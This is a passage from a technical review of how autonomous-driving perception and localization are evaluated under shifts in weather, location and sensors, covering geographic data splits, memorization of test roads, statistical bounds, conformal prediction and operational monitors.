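The same tests include two drives in snow, both from the January afternoon mentioned above. SuperPoint and SuperGlue located 89.0% of images within 1 m on a business campus and 64.7% in the countryside. The test included only one drive at each place, with no drive in clear weather for comparison, so it can't show whether snow is a more serious problem in the countryside. Wenzel and colleagues note that the countryside scenes are uniform and repetitive, which would make localization difficult in summer too.

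They do have a matched comparison for visual odometry, which estimates a car's motion from successive images. They ran two programs, both using cameras and motion sensors, on an afternoon drive and a night drive near the Maximilianeum, a palace in Munich. The table gives the percentage of road segments on which the accumulated error stayed within the widest of three limits.

| Program | Afternoon | Night |
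|---|---|---|
| Basalt | 94.3% | 27.2% |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 79.4% | 56.1% |

Basalt did better than ORB-SLAM3 by day and much worse at night. Wenzel and colleagues suggest this is because Basalt follows small changes in brightness between images, while ORB-SLAM3 matches distinctive features. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of night on one program and assume it is the same for another.

Even here, the drives differ in more than daylight. The afternoon drive was in February under a clear sky, and the night drive was in May under cloud. Fair weather can also be easier for unexpected reasons. On another Munich loop, both programs did better in sun than under cloud, probably because shadows on the road added detail to track in the camera images.

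### Driving among snowbanks with a clear-day map

Lisus and colleagues noticed that a lidar localization program performed worse on their suburban route than in earlier published tests. The program uses ICP to align each new lidar scan with a map from a previous drive. It matches shapes and has no trained component, so its errors are not failures of learned perception. The errors are still relevant because a learned system may take its position from such a program, and because the experiment is unusually well controlled.

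Ploughed snow lay along the roadside on five of the ten drives. The researchers made one map on a clear day and another when there were snowbanks, then located the remaining drives on each map. The table shows the root-mean-square vertical error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Map | Clear drives | Drives among snowbanks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.030 m | 0.189 m |
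| Snowbanks | 0.171 m | 0.056 m |

With the clear-day map, the error rises by 0.159 m among the snowbanks. Using a map that already contains the banks removes 0.133 m of that increase, or 84%. The snowbank map also works badly on clear days, so the main problem is the mismatch between map and street, not the snow itself. The program treats the top of a snowbank as ground and places the car at the wrong height.

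The remaining difference, between 0.030 m and 0.056 m, is hard to interpret because the reference positions on this route are accurate only to about 0.03 m.

Whether these errors count as failures depends on the definition. With the clear-day map, the sideways error rose only from 0.014 m to 0.025 m, which would hardly affect steering. The researchers count a drive as successful if its forward and sideways errors both stay below 3 m, and every drive passed with either map. A developer who instead set a limit of 0.1 m on vertical error would find a clear effect of snow. The errors are averages over whole drives, so they don't show how often a single large error occurred.

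The remedy may also be less practical than it appears from the table. All the banks came from the same storm, and the snowbank map was tested on drives among similar banks. After a thaw or more ploughing, it might be nearly as outdated as the clear-day map.

### Applying the results to ordinary weather and other streets

A matched comparison can establish how much a condition affects a given system on the recorded route if there are several drives in each condition. The Ithaca road test comes closest to this, with equal numbers of images from the same places and five drives in each kind of weather. RobotCar Seasons has only one drive in each condition, which is enough to show that night had a very large effect on 2017 methods but not enough to show whether rain or snow has the larger effect.

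None of these datasets shows how often the conditions occur. Snow makes up a fifth of the Ithaca road test because the researchers gave each kind of weather the same number of images. The sun-trained model's five scores for distant road average 50.5, but that average applies to driving in which snow is as common as sunshine. A developer needs the real share of driving in each condition, including the missing mass, which is the total share for conditions that nobody recorded.

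Applying an effect measured on one route to other streets also requires assuming that it is the same size there. Suppose a detector on the recorded route misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters in sun and five in 1,000 in snow. In a second city, it misses two in 1,000 in sun. If snow multiplies the miss rate by five everywhere, the developer can expect ten misses in 1,000 encounters in snow in the second city. If narrow streets and high snowbanks there raise the factor to eight, the rate is 16 in 1,000. The recordings from the first route can't show which factor applies in the second city.

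Tests in Oxford and Pittsburgh show that such effects vary with the surroundings. Toft and colleagues found that the seasons made little difference to daytime localization in Oxford, where most images show building facades. They tested Active Search on an 8.5 km route through Pittsburgh, using a map made in April, before the trees had leaves. It located 52.5% of images within 0.25 m when the trees were bare and 28.8% when they were in leaf. Across all the Pittsburgh drives, it located 55.2% of images in the urban parts of the route but only 12.7% in the parks.

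Which season is hardest can depend on the place. In *ROVER*, Schmidt, Daubermann and colleagues (2024) made 39 recordings with a small robot similar to a lawnmower at five sites such as gardens and parks. Most of the localization and mapping programs they tested did poorly in low light and dense vegetation, particularly in summer and autumn. A team that had recorded only city streets might have expected winter to be worse.

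Splitting one route into urban streets, suburbs and parks gives a first indication of how much the effect varies. But the parts share the same region, the same vehicle and often the same few days of bad weather, so the effect could vary more between cities. To measure that variation, researchers need drives in snow and in clear weather on each of several separate routes.

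## Tests on routes not used in development

For *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus and colleagues made 60 drives, including repeats, on nine separate routes, 643 km in all. They tested two localization programs, one using radar and one using lidar, both tuned almost exclusively on suburban and industrial-style roads. The results show how programs tuned on some roads perform on others. They can't show whether snow has the same effect everywhere, because only the suburban and industrial routes include snow.

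Each program locates the car on a map made from an earlier drive of the same route. The programs therefore had maps of the other routes, but the researchers had not used those routes to choose the settings. A drive counts as a failure if the average forward or sideways error reaches 3 m. The researchers left out the urban route because its reference positions differ by up to 80 cm between drives.

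| Route | Radar failures | Lidar failures |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Industrial | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Forest | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Farm | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Tunnel | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Skyway (highway) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Regional highway | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Freeway | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

On the suburban and industrial routes, both programs succeeded in all 13 drives. The zero-failure bound for 13 independent drives is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. On the rural and highway routes, the radar program failed in 11 of 29 drives (38%) and the lidar program in 14 of 29 (48%), both far above the bound. The calculation was correct, but the bound applies only to further drives on the suburban and industrial routes.

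Counting routes instead of drives would have given a better warning. With no failures on two routes, the upper bound on the share of routes where a program fails at least once is 78%. Radar failed on four of the six other routes and lidar on three, which is consistent with that bound.

Counting routes also weakens the evidence that tuning caused the difference. If radar would have failed on four of the eight routes regardless of its settings, all four would fall among the six new ones 21% of the time by chance. The new roads may also be harder whatever the settings. Both programs match shapes, and a tunnel wall looks much the same for hundreds of metres, so it gives little information about how far along the car is. Retuning the programs on the new routes would help show whether the tuning or the roads caused the difference, but Lisus and colleagues didn't report such a test.

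These failures come from mostly geometric methods rather than learned ones. They show that a program can work perfectly on the kind of road its developers tuned it for and fail on others.

The counts also imply that radar and lidar failed together on six of the 29 drives, or 21%. If their failures were independent, multiplying their separate failure rates would predict 18%, so on average the two sensors look nearly independent. But both failed on every skyway drive, so a second sensor would not have helped there.

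One radar odometry program had no failures on any route. Its estimate of the car's motion drifted by less than 3% of the distance in all 60 drives, compared with 53 for a radar program that relies on matching shapes. Lisus and colleagues attribute the perfect record to its developers having worked with early data from the same dataset. Another possible explanation is that the program also measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the radar echo, which works even where the surroundings have no useful shape. Either way, the 60 drives are not a test on new routes, so the zero-failure bound of 4.9% applies at most to further drives on roads that had already influenced the design.

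### Test roads that the model has already seen

A learned model can also depend on a place by memorizing it. The clearest case is online mapping, in which a network draws the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from the car's current sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) measured how often the test samples in two popular datasets come from roads that also appear in the training data. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 m of a training sample, as did 41.9% in Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities.

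They then divided each dataset into separate areas, with similar kinds of neighbourhood in the training and test sets, and retrained the networks. The table shows the average precision of MapTRv2, a network that uses camera images. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one (0.5, 1 or 1.5 m).

| Test locations | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, with shared roads | 72.7 | 65.3 |
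| Other areas of the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Other cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

After training on the original nuScenes split, MapTR, an earlier version of MapTRv2, drew road edges that were completely hidden in the images, probably because it recognized the place and had memorized its layout. Adding frames from the same drives made this problem worse. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. A team that tested on the original split would have greatly overestimated the benefit of denser recording.

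A geographic split also changes the test roads, and the new ones could be harder for other reasons. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) includes a check on this. Its mapping network, which adds aerial images to the car's own sensors, scored 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on a geographic one. The network scored 54.0 on the few places in the original test data that lie outside the training area, almost the same as on the geographic split.

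Results in one new city may not apply to another. In Lilja and colleagues' tests on Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 48.8 when Pittsburgh was the test city, 47.2 for Miami and 40.5 for the remaining cities together. The researchers recommend averaging such results, but the average doesn't show the lowest score, which matters more to anyone planning to drive in those cities.

*Polymap* (2025) reports that most mapping methods still used the overlapping split. *MapLightning* (2026) defaults to a geographic split for mapping but keeps the original, overlapping split for object detection, on the grounds that shared roads matter less for objects that move. This is reasonable for detecting a passing car, but less so if the detector has learned which walls and signs at a junction are not vehicles.

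### Driving models on unfamiliar streets

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) looks for the same problem in end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In the benchmark NAVSIMv1, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. The paper's geographic split reduces that share to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in both the training and test sets.

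Poh and colleagues tested both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, which makes their comparison more careful than most. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the version from the original split had often trained on another drive through the same place. They also included Ego-MLP, a model that plans from the car's own motion, without cameras or lidar, and so can't recognize a street. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes leaving the road, collisions, close approaches and slow progress.

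| Model | Mean score, original split | Mean score, geographic split | Scenes scoring zero, original | Scenes scoring zero, geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The share of scenes scoring zero is closer to a failure rate than the mean score. It roughly doubles for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, although DrivoR's mean falls by only 3.4 points. Ego-MLP's small loss gives an idea of how much the difference in training sets matters, apart from any effect of place recognition.

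Comparing the scenes gives stronger evidence of memorization. DiffusionDrive's original version led by 6.9 points where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The loss also remained when the researchers removed map drawing from training, so the models had memorized places even without being trained to draw maps.

Testing each version on its own test set would have hidden most of this. LTF would have appeared to lose only 0.3 points, because the geographic test set is easier. Even Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher on it.

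According to Poh and colleagues, an earlier study by Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no loss for DrivoR on a benchmark that includes computer-generated views of recorded scenes. But when Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh for DiffusionDrive and LTF and tested them on ordinary recordings, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. These results are good evidence of memorization on recorded roads. The two studies used different models and different tests, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist in generated views.

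A move to another country can have a larger effect. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a driving model called SparseDrive on only the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The average path error rose from 0.61 m in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 m in Singapore. The collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.01% to 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in the three districts, a fivefold difference within one city. The comparison has no model trained in Singapore, so some of the increase may come from harder streets.

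### From Germany to the United States

An older experiment shows how misleading a drop in accuracy in a new country can be. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar detector called PointRCNN on KITTI, a dataset from the area around Karlsruhe, and tested it on four newer datasets recorded mainly in American cities. One was Waymo's, from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. For clearly visible cars within 30 m, the German-trained detector had an average precision of 11.9 on the Waymo data, compared with 85.3 for a detector trained on Waymo data.

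The first detector located many of the American cars that were counted as missed, but it got their size wrong. The test counts a car as found only if the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least 70%, and American cars are larger than German ones. When Wang and colleagues kept the position and direction of the detected boxes but gave them the correct size, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. Similarly, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on the German data as the local one once the required overlap fell below 40%.

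The failure rate in a new country therefore depends heavily on the definition of a failure. The move may have had little effect on the number of missed cars, but it greatly increased the number of boxes that ended too soon. Such errors matter when a car is planning to pass a long pickup truck.

Further training on just ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the original score to 70.9. Adjusting the German data to the average size of American cars, without using any local labels, raised the original score to 53.3. These 2020 results cover only cars and one older detector, so they don't show that ten scenes are enough for pedestrians or for snow.

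### What changes along with the place

Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues found another large difference, which is easy to misread, in their Ithaca recordings. They tested a road-detection network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images taken in clear weather. Its predicted road overlapped the true road in Ithaca by 50.2%, compared with 89.5% for a copy trained on Ithaca data.

Most of that gap probably comes from differences in labels and training data rather than from Ithaca itself. The Cityscapes training labels mark only the visible road, but the Ithaca test also counts road hidden under snow or behind cars, so a model can lose points even when it does exactly what it was trained to do. The Ithaca training set was also almost four times as large, and it included snow and night. The reverse test supports this explanation. On Cityscapes, the Ithaca-trained copy scored 74.7% and the Cityscapes-trained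 copy 72.8%. If unfamiliar streets were the main problem, the Ithaca-trained copy should have done worse there. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues blame weak labels and errors in the reference data.

Differences between sensors can also confuse the results. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes, but it located nearby cars better in the Waymo data, scoring 78.8 there and 73.4 in nuScenes for boxes seen from above. It did better in unfamiliar cities because Waymo's lidar gave it better measurements, with about ten times as many points per car.

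Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, point out that comparisons between existing datasets inevitably mix the effects of sensors and surroundings. They separated the two by recording identical simulated scenes with cameras placed as on an SUV and as on a small car, where they sit 50 cm lower. Detectors trained on one arrangement did significantly worse on the other. A company that puts its software into a different model of car may therefore lose accuracy even on the same streets.

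*MAGneT-3D* (2026), which tests detectors across four datasets, adds that the datasets use different lists of object types and that objects tend to appear in different positions around the car from one dataset to another. The table lists the main differences and ways to isolate them.

| What changes | Example | How to separate it from the place |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Far more lidar points per car in Waymo than in nuScenes | Drive one vehicle in both places, or record the same scenes with both sets of sensors |
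| Labelling rules | Hidden road counts in Ithaca but not in the Cityscapes training labels | Relabel a sample from each place under one rule |
| Car sizes | Smaller cars in Germany | Substitute the correct sizes and score again |
| Weather and light | KITTI contains only clear days | Compare drives in the same condition |
| Difficulty of the scenes | Ego-MLP scored higher on the new test set | Test models with and without local training on the same scenes |
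| Road design and traffic | Traffic keeps left in Singapore | Hold the other differences constant and use several places |

Researchers can do some of this when they design the dataset. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces recordings with no map overlap between the training and test areas but similar speeds, curves and numbers of stops in each. If a model does worse in the test area, faster driving or sharper bends are then less likely to be the cause. This matching helps explain a drop in performance, but the test can underestimate the failure rate in a real second city, which may well have sharper bends.

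### Splitting data by place, by day and by both

Which failures a test can reveal depends on what its data share with the training data.

| Split | Shared by training and test data | Claim that the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| By frame | Places and drives | Other frames from the recorded drives |
| By day | Places | Another day on the same route |
| By place | Days, with their weather and light | Other places nearby, on the recorded days |
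| By place and day | Region, and usually the vehicle | Another day at other places nearby |
| By city | Often the vehicle and labelling rules | Another city, with each test city as one trial |

Splitting the data by day is right for a shuttle bus that will always drive the recorded route. Its software may legitimately use what it has learned about that road, although the test should include days after roadworks have changed the layout. The same test is too easy for a car that will drive elsewhere.

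With repeated drives, a team can test performance on new places and new days separately. The Ithaca road data cover 590 places on 25 drives, five in each kind of weather. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues trained on 459 of those places. Suppose a team does the same but also holds out one drive in each kind of weather. If every drive took place on a different day, the images fall into four groups, according to whether the place and the day were used in training.

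| | 20 training drives | 5 held-out drives |
|---|---|---|
| 459 training places | 9,180 images for training | 2,295 images of known places on new days |
| 131 held-out places | 2,620 images of new places on known days | 655 images of new places on new days |

If errors are much more common at new places on known days than at known places on new days, the team should probably record other roads before recording the same one for another winter. The last group gives the most realistic result for a new street on a new day. But it contains only one snowy drive, and all 131 places are on one route, so it can't support a strong claim about snow or another town.

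The held-out places must also be far enough from the training places. Lilja and colleagues count overlap within 5 m of the car, but a camera can see a junction 40 m ahead, so the same junction may appear in both training and test images. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues avoided this by choosing test places that were not visible from the training places. *MapGCLR* (2026) describes an automatic way to find overlapping drives, which puts all vehicle positions into one coordinate system and draws a box around each that covers the area the sensors can perceive. Keeping training boxes separate from test boxes is safer than separating the positions alone.

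If a team changes a threshold or another setting after looking at failures on a route, that route has become part of development, even if the network never trained on its images. The team can still use the route to check that a repair works, but needs another one to estimate how the repaired system will perform elsewhere.

Testing only in new places uses them up quickly. Suppose a team tests a finished system in six cities not used in development and counts a city as a failure if the system misses its target there. If all six pass, up to 39% of cities could still fail under the zero-failure bound. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 cities without a failure, chosen at random from all the cities where the system is meant to work.

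## Statistical guarantees under changed conditions

Few developers could test in 59 cities before launching a service. The alternative is to use data from recorded places to estimate what will happen in new ones. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about what the data don't cover, so it matters whether anyone can check that assumption before the vehicles arrive.

### Reweighting known conditions

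The mildest change is a new mix of familiar conditions. Suppose a team has driven a route 40 times, once in snow, and wants to know how often its system would fail in a city where 20% of drives are in snow. Each drive gets a weight, which is its condition's share of driving in the new city divided by that condition's share of the test. Snow made up 2.5% of the test, so the snowy drive gets a weight of 0.2/0.025 = 8. The other 39 drives get 0.8/0.975, or about 0.82 each. The weighted failure rate is

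λ = Σ w(i) × y(i) / Σ w(i),

where w(i) is the weight of drive i, and y(i) is 1 if the system failed on that drive and 0 if it didn't. This is the weighted sum over conditions again, estimated drive by drive.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size here is 1,600/90.3, or about 18 drives rather than 40. Only one of the 40 drives was in snow, so the estimate for snow depends entirely on that drive. If the system failed on it, the estimated failure rate in the new city is at least 20%; otherwise, snow adds nothing to the estimate.

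Counting the test as even 18 independent trials overstates the evidence. Without any failures, 18 such trials would bound the failure rate at about 15%. But a system that fails on 90% of snowy drives and 1.8% of other drives would fail on 19% of drives in the new city, and would still have a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The correct bound is therefore 19%, compared with 7.2% for a city with the same weather as the test.

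More driving in other weather would help little. The one snowy drive would still have a fifth of the weight in the estimate, which limits the effective sample size to 25 however many drives without snow the team adds. Adding seven snowy drives instead would raise it to 47.

Reweighting cannot account for a condition that has no data. If the new city also has freezing fog on 5% of drives and the team has never recorded any, the weight would be 5% divided by zero. The weighted estimate then covers only the other 95% of drives, and a cautious team has to add five percentage points to the estimated failure rate, as if the system failed on every drive in freezing fog.

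Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, require that every input that occurs in the new place could also have appeared in the old data, and that the correct label for a given input does not depend on the place. According to *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), a change in the mix of inputs can often be observed without labels, but a change in the relation between inputs and labels cannot be identified.

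More specific conditions, such as snow on a narrow street, make the second requirement more plausible. But each covers fewer drives, so the weights become more extreme and more conditions have no data.

### The worst case within a set distance

An assessor who can't say how the new place will differ may still be willing to say by how much. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, give guarantees that hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the test data. One of their distances, based on the chi-squared statistic, is

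ρ = ½ Σ q(c) × (q′(c)/q(c) − 1)²,

where q(c) is the share of condition c in the test data and q′(c) its share in the new place. If the failure rate in the test data is p, the highest failure rate at any distance up to ρ is

p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

as long as this is no more than 1. (The paper prints the formula beside a distance without the factor of ½, but the two only agree if it is included.)

An increase from 2.5% snow to 20% snow gives a distance of about 0.63. If the system fails once in 10,000 trials under the original conditions, the worst case at that distance is about one failure in 88, more than a hundred times the original rate. The worst case is this high because the calculation covers every change of the same size, not just a change in snow, and one such change is an increase in exactly the situations where the system fails. To guarantee one failure in 10,000 after any change of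 this size, the team would need a failure rate of about one in 126 million under the original conditions.

A distance of only about 0.00005 allows the failure rate to double from the original one in 10,000 in the worst case. A rise in the share of snow from 2.5% to 2.66% is enough to produce that distance.

Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of distance a longstanding problem and describe their own method of estimating it as heuristic. The method is based on the idea that future data may well shift in the directions in which existing data already vary. When they shifted the test data in this way for nine standard prediction problems, intervals designed to contain 95% of the true values frequently contained fewer, even when the shift was small.

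Repeated drives of the same route vary in weather, light and traffic, but not in street width or junction design. The recordings therefore contain no information about how much two towns differ, and a statistical distance based on them covers only the kinds of change that have already occurred on that route.

A team needs data from several places to measure the variation between them. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) gives a bound for a similar problem. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. The bound treats the clients as a random sample from one population and covers new clients from any other population within a distance ε of the first. It approaches the ordinary bound, which assumes no shift, as the number of clients grows and ε shrinks. If routes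 replace clients, a team with one route has a sample of one. A hundred routes would make the bound much tighter, but the team would still have to choose ε.

When each trial either fails or doesn't, choosing a distance is also close to circular, because once p is fixed, each distance corresponds to exactly one worst-case failure rate. For a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, choosing a distance of 0.0005 is the same as assuming that it will fail at most twice in 1,000 trials in the new place. The calculation adds information only with independent evidence about the distance, such as weather records showing that the mix of conditions changes very little.

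*Not all distributional shifts are equal* reduces the pessimism by combining both methods. It reweights the data for the change in inputs, which is observable, and applies the worst case only to the relation between inputs and labels. In the snow example, the weights would account for the extra snow, and the distance would only need to cover differences such as narrower streets. That distance can be smaller, but one route gives no basis for choosing it either.

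### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose a team has a score for each of N drives, such as the largest error in any pedestrian's position. If these scores and the next drive's score are exchangeable, so that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, and

P(new score ≤ k-th smallest old score) ≥ k/(N + 1).

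To set a limit that the error exceeds at most a share ε of the time, the team takes the kth-smallest error from N drives, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This works for any neural network and any distribution of errors. With 40 drives and ε = 5%, k is 39, so the limit is the second-largest error. With only one snowy drive, the best available guarantee is a 50% chance that the error on the next snowy drive stays within the limit.

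The guarantee depends entirely on exchangeability, and Cauchois and colleagues note that it fails even if only the mix of inputs changes. The methods for grouped data described earlier have the same weakness.

### A robot that changes its own data

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to help a four-legged robot cross a room without hitting chairs. An existing neural network draws a box around each chair it detects. The researchers enlarge every box by a fixed margin, and planning software then looks for a path outside the boxes.

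If the margin is calculated from the detector's errors while the robot walks through some rooms, it is correct for the paths the robot took on those walks but may not be correct once the robot uses it. The margin enlarges the boxes around the chairs, so the planner chooses other paths and the robot sees the chairs from positions that were not in the data. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift.

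One study scored a chair detector in a way that did not depend on the path taken. In each of 400 simulated rooms, measuring 8 m by 8 m and containing one to five chairs, the researchers checked the detector from 2,000 fixed positions. The room's score was the smallest margin that, added to each side of the detector's boxes, would cover all visible chairs from every one of those positions. They then chose a margin that would, with 99% confidence, fall short in at most 15% of new rooms. This margin was about 0.75 m, compared with only 0.05 m for a version that averaged the errors over positions.

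The table shows results from 100 new simulated rooms. A misdetection means the robot's map marked part of a chair as free space at some point. One of the planner's two settings put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal as the other.

| Margin based on | Planner setting | Misdetections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst position | Normal | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | Goal-focused | 2% | 0% |
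| Average position | Normal | 54% | 14% |
| Average position | Goal-focused | 64% | 2% |

Although the smaller margin also came from conformal prediction, it was far from meeting its 15% target. With the goal-focused planner, it had more misdetections but far fewer collisions.

Dixit and colleagues then tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. With the large margin, it stayed safe in 90% of them. With the small margin, it had misdetections in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. This is good evidence that the large margin works better, but weaker evidence for the 15% limit, because three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones, so they were not exchangeable with the calibration data and the guarantee did not strictly apply. The good result suggests that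 the method tolerated this change.

A team with little data also has to decide how to divide it between training and calibration. When the researchers used 200 rooms to train the detector further and 200 to calibrate the margin, a margin of 0.64 m was enough and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in only 76%. Dividing five snowy drives is much harder than dividing 400 rooms.

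The method assumes that obstacles stand still and that new rooms come from the same population as the calibration rooms. For a car, the equivalent of a room would be a street, and one route offers only a small set of related streets. The margin of 0.75 m, added around every parked car, could also make a narrow street impassable.

### Failure types missing from the data

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied how a change in the kinds of failure affects such a guarantee. A person watches recorded or simulated flights of a small drone and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the drone comes within a certain distance of a stored state. Conformal prediction sets this distance so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share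 of unsafe flights.

In one simulation, the drone could hit pillars in the upper or the lower half of a room. The researchers built the alarm from 25 unsafe flights and aimed for a miss rate of 5%. They then changed how often flights started in each half, which changed how often the drone hit each group of pillars.

When about six of the 25 stored failures came from flights that started in the upper half of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the new mix of starting points, even if all flights started there. With none from there, the miss rate rose sharply as those flights became more common. A few examples of each type were therefore enough in this simple room, where new collisions with a pillar happen close to old ones. A pedestrian missed in snow may not resemble earlier misses so closely.

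The study also gives an upper limit on the miss rate after a change:

ε + (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new failures, the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. If 10% of new failures are of a type absent from the data, d is 0.1 and the limit is 23%. An alarm that missed all of those and kept its 5% miss rate for the others would miss 14.5%. The limit can be far above the actual miss rate. For the alarm with a quarter of its failures from the upper half, the limit rises to about 95% when all flights start there, but the measured miss rate stayed near 5%.

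This is encouraging for changes in the operational profile, provided that the data include failures in every important condition. It doesn't help with an unrecorded condition, because d depends on how common that condition will be, which the recordings can't show.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Recording drives through a new city costs little compared with labelling the images, so a developer might hope to estimate the system's accuracy there from unlabelled recordings.

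This can't work in general. In winter, for example, a white mound at the kerb may be a snowbank or a snow-covered car. If one city bans winter street parking and another doesn't, the same image can have different correct labels in the two cities. A detector that reports no car would usually be right in the first city and often wrong in the second, even though the unlabelled images might be identical.

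Garg and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled home data and the new images, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new place only with an assumption that fixes the correct labels there. They conclude that finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. A classifier reports a car in a patch of kerb whenever it detects a car-like outline. In its home city, half the patches contain a car. The outline appears in 90% of patches with a car and 30% of patches without one. In the new city, the outline appears in 36% of all patches, and nobody has labelled any of them.

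| | Home | New city, if an outline is as reliable a sign of a car as at home | New city, if cars and empty kerbs look the same as at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with a car | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| Cars missed | 10% | 23% | 10% |

Both columns for the new city fit the unlabelled data perfectly, yet they differ on whether the system has become better or worse, and the answer also depends on whether one counts all errors or only missed cars. The middle column assumes covariate shift and the last assumes label shift. Under either assumption, a developer can reweight the home data and calculate the accuracy. The unlabelled images can't show which assumption is correct, but a few hundred random patches labelled by hand could.

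Shai Ben-David and colleagues had proved related results about learning a good model for a new place from labelled home data and unlabelled new data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out the three assumptions involved:

- The correct label for a given image is the same in both places.
- The images from the two places are similar, in the sense that no two candidate models disagree much more often in one place than in the other.
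- At least one candidate model would do well in both places.

The last two conditions, similar images and a model that suits both places, are both necessary. If the images are similar and the labels consistent but no model suits both places, the learner's error can exceed one half with high probability, which is worse than tossing a coin. A developer can check the similarity of the images without labels, but needs labels from the new place to check whether any model does well in both.

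Methods that rely on a further assumption can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one called average thresholded confidence. The developer chooses a confidence level so that the share of home images below it equals the classifier's error rate at home. The estimated error rate in the new place is the share of new images below the same level. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of home images and 12% of the new ones fall below the level, the estimate is 12%.

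In experiments on several collections of images and other data, the method of Garg and colleagues was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It assumes that confidence falls as errors increase, and that the relationship between them is the same as in the original conditions. This assumption would be false for a network that is confidently wrong about snow-covered cars, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of shift.

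The method is also meant for classifiers, which give an answer for every image, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian often produces no detection whose confidence could be checked. An estimate that is off by even one percentage point is too imprecise to show whether a system meets a limit of one failure in 10,000.

Repeated drives could test the assumption. A team could set the confidence level on sunny drives, use it to predict accuracy on snowy drives of the same route, and compare the prediction with the accuracy measured from labels. If the two were close, the team would have a reason to trust the method for snow on that route, though it still wouldn't know whether the method works in another city.

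### Monitors that restrict operation

A developer may reply that the system doesn't have to work everywhere, and certify it for a smaller operational domain. The car then needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar input and makes the car slow down, stop or hand over control.

This argument is strong when the excluded condition is familiar. Recognising heavy snow is easier than finding pedestrians in it, and the team can record snow to test the monitor. The argument is weaker for conditions that nobody has listed. Hodge and colleagues distinguish input outside the declared domain from input inside it that the model never learned properly. For a detector of European traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, so a check on location or weather would not stop the car.

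The monitor also has a failure rate. Suppose 10% of drives in a new city involve unfamiliar conditions and the system fails on one in ten of those, which is one failure in 100 drives overall. A monitor that recognises 95% of the unfamiliar conditions in time reduces this to one in 2,000, if its misses are independent of the system's failures. But both may depend on the same camera, so they may fail on the same drives. If the system fails on every unfamiliar drive that the monitor misses, the rate is one in 200.

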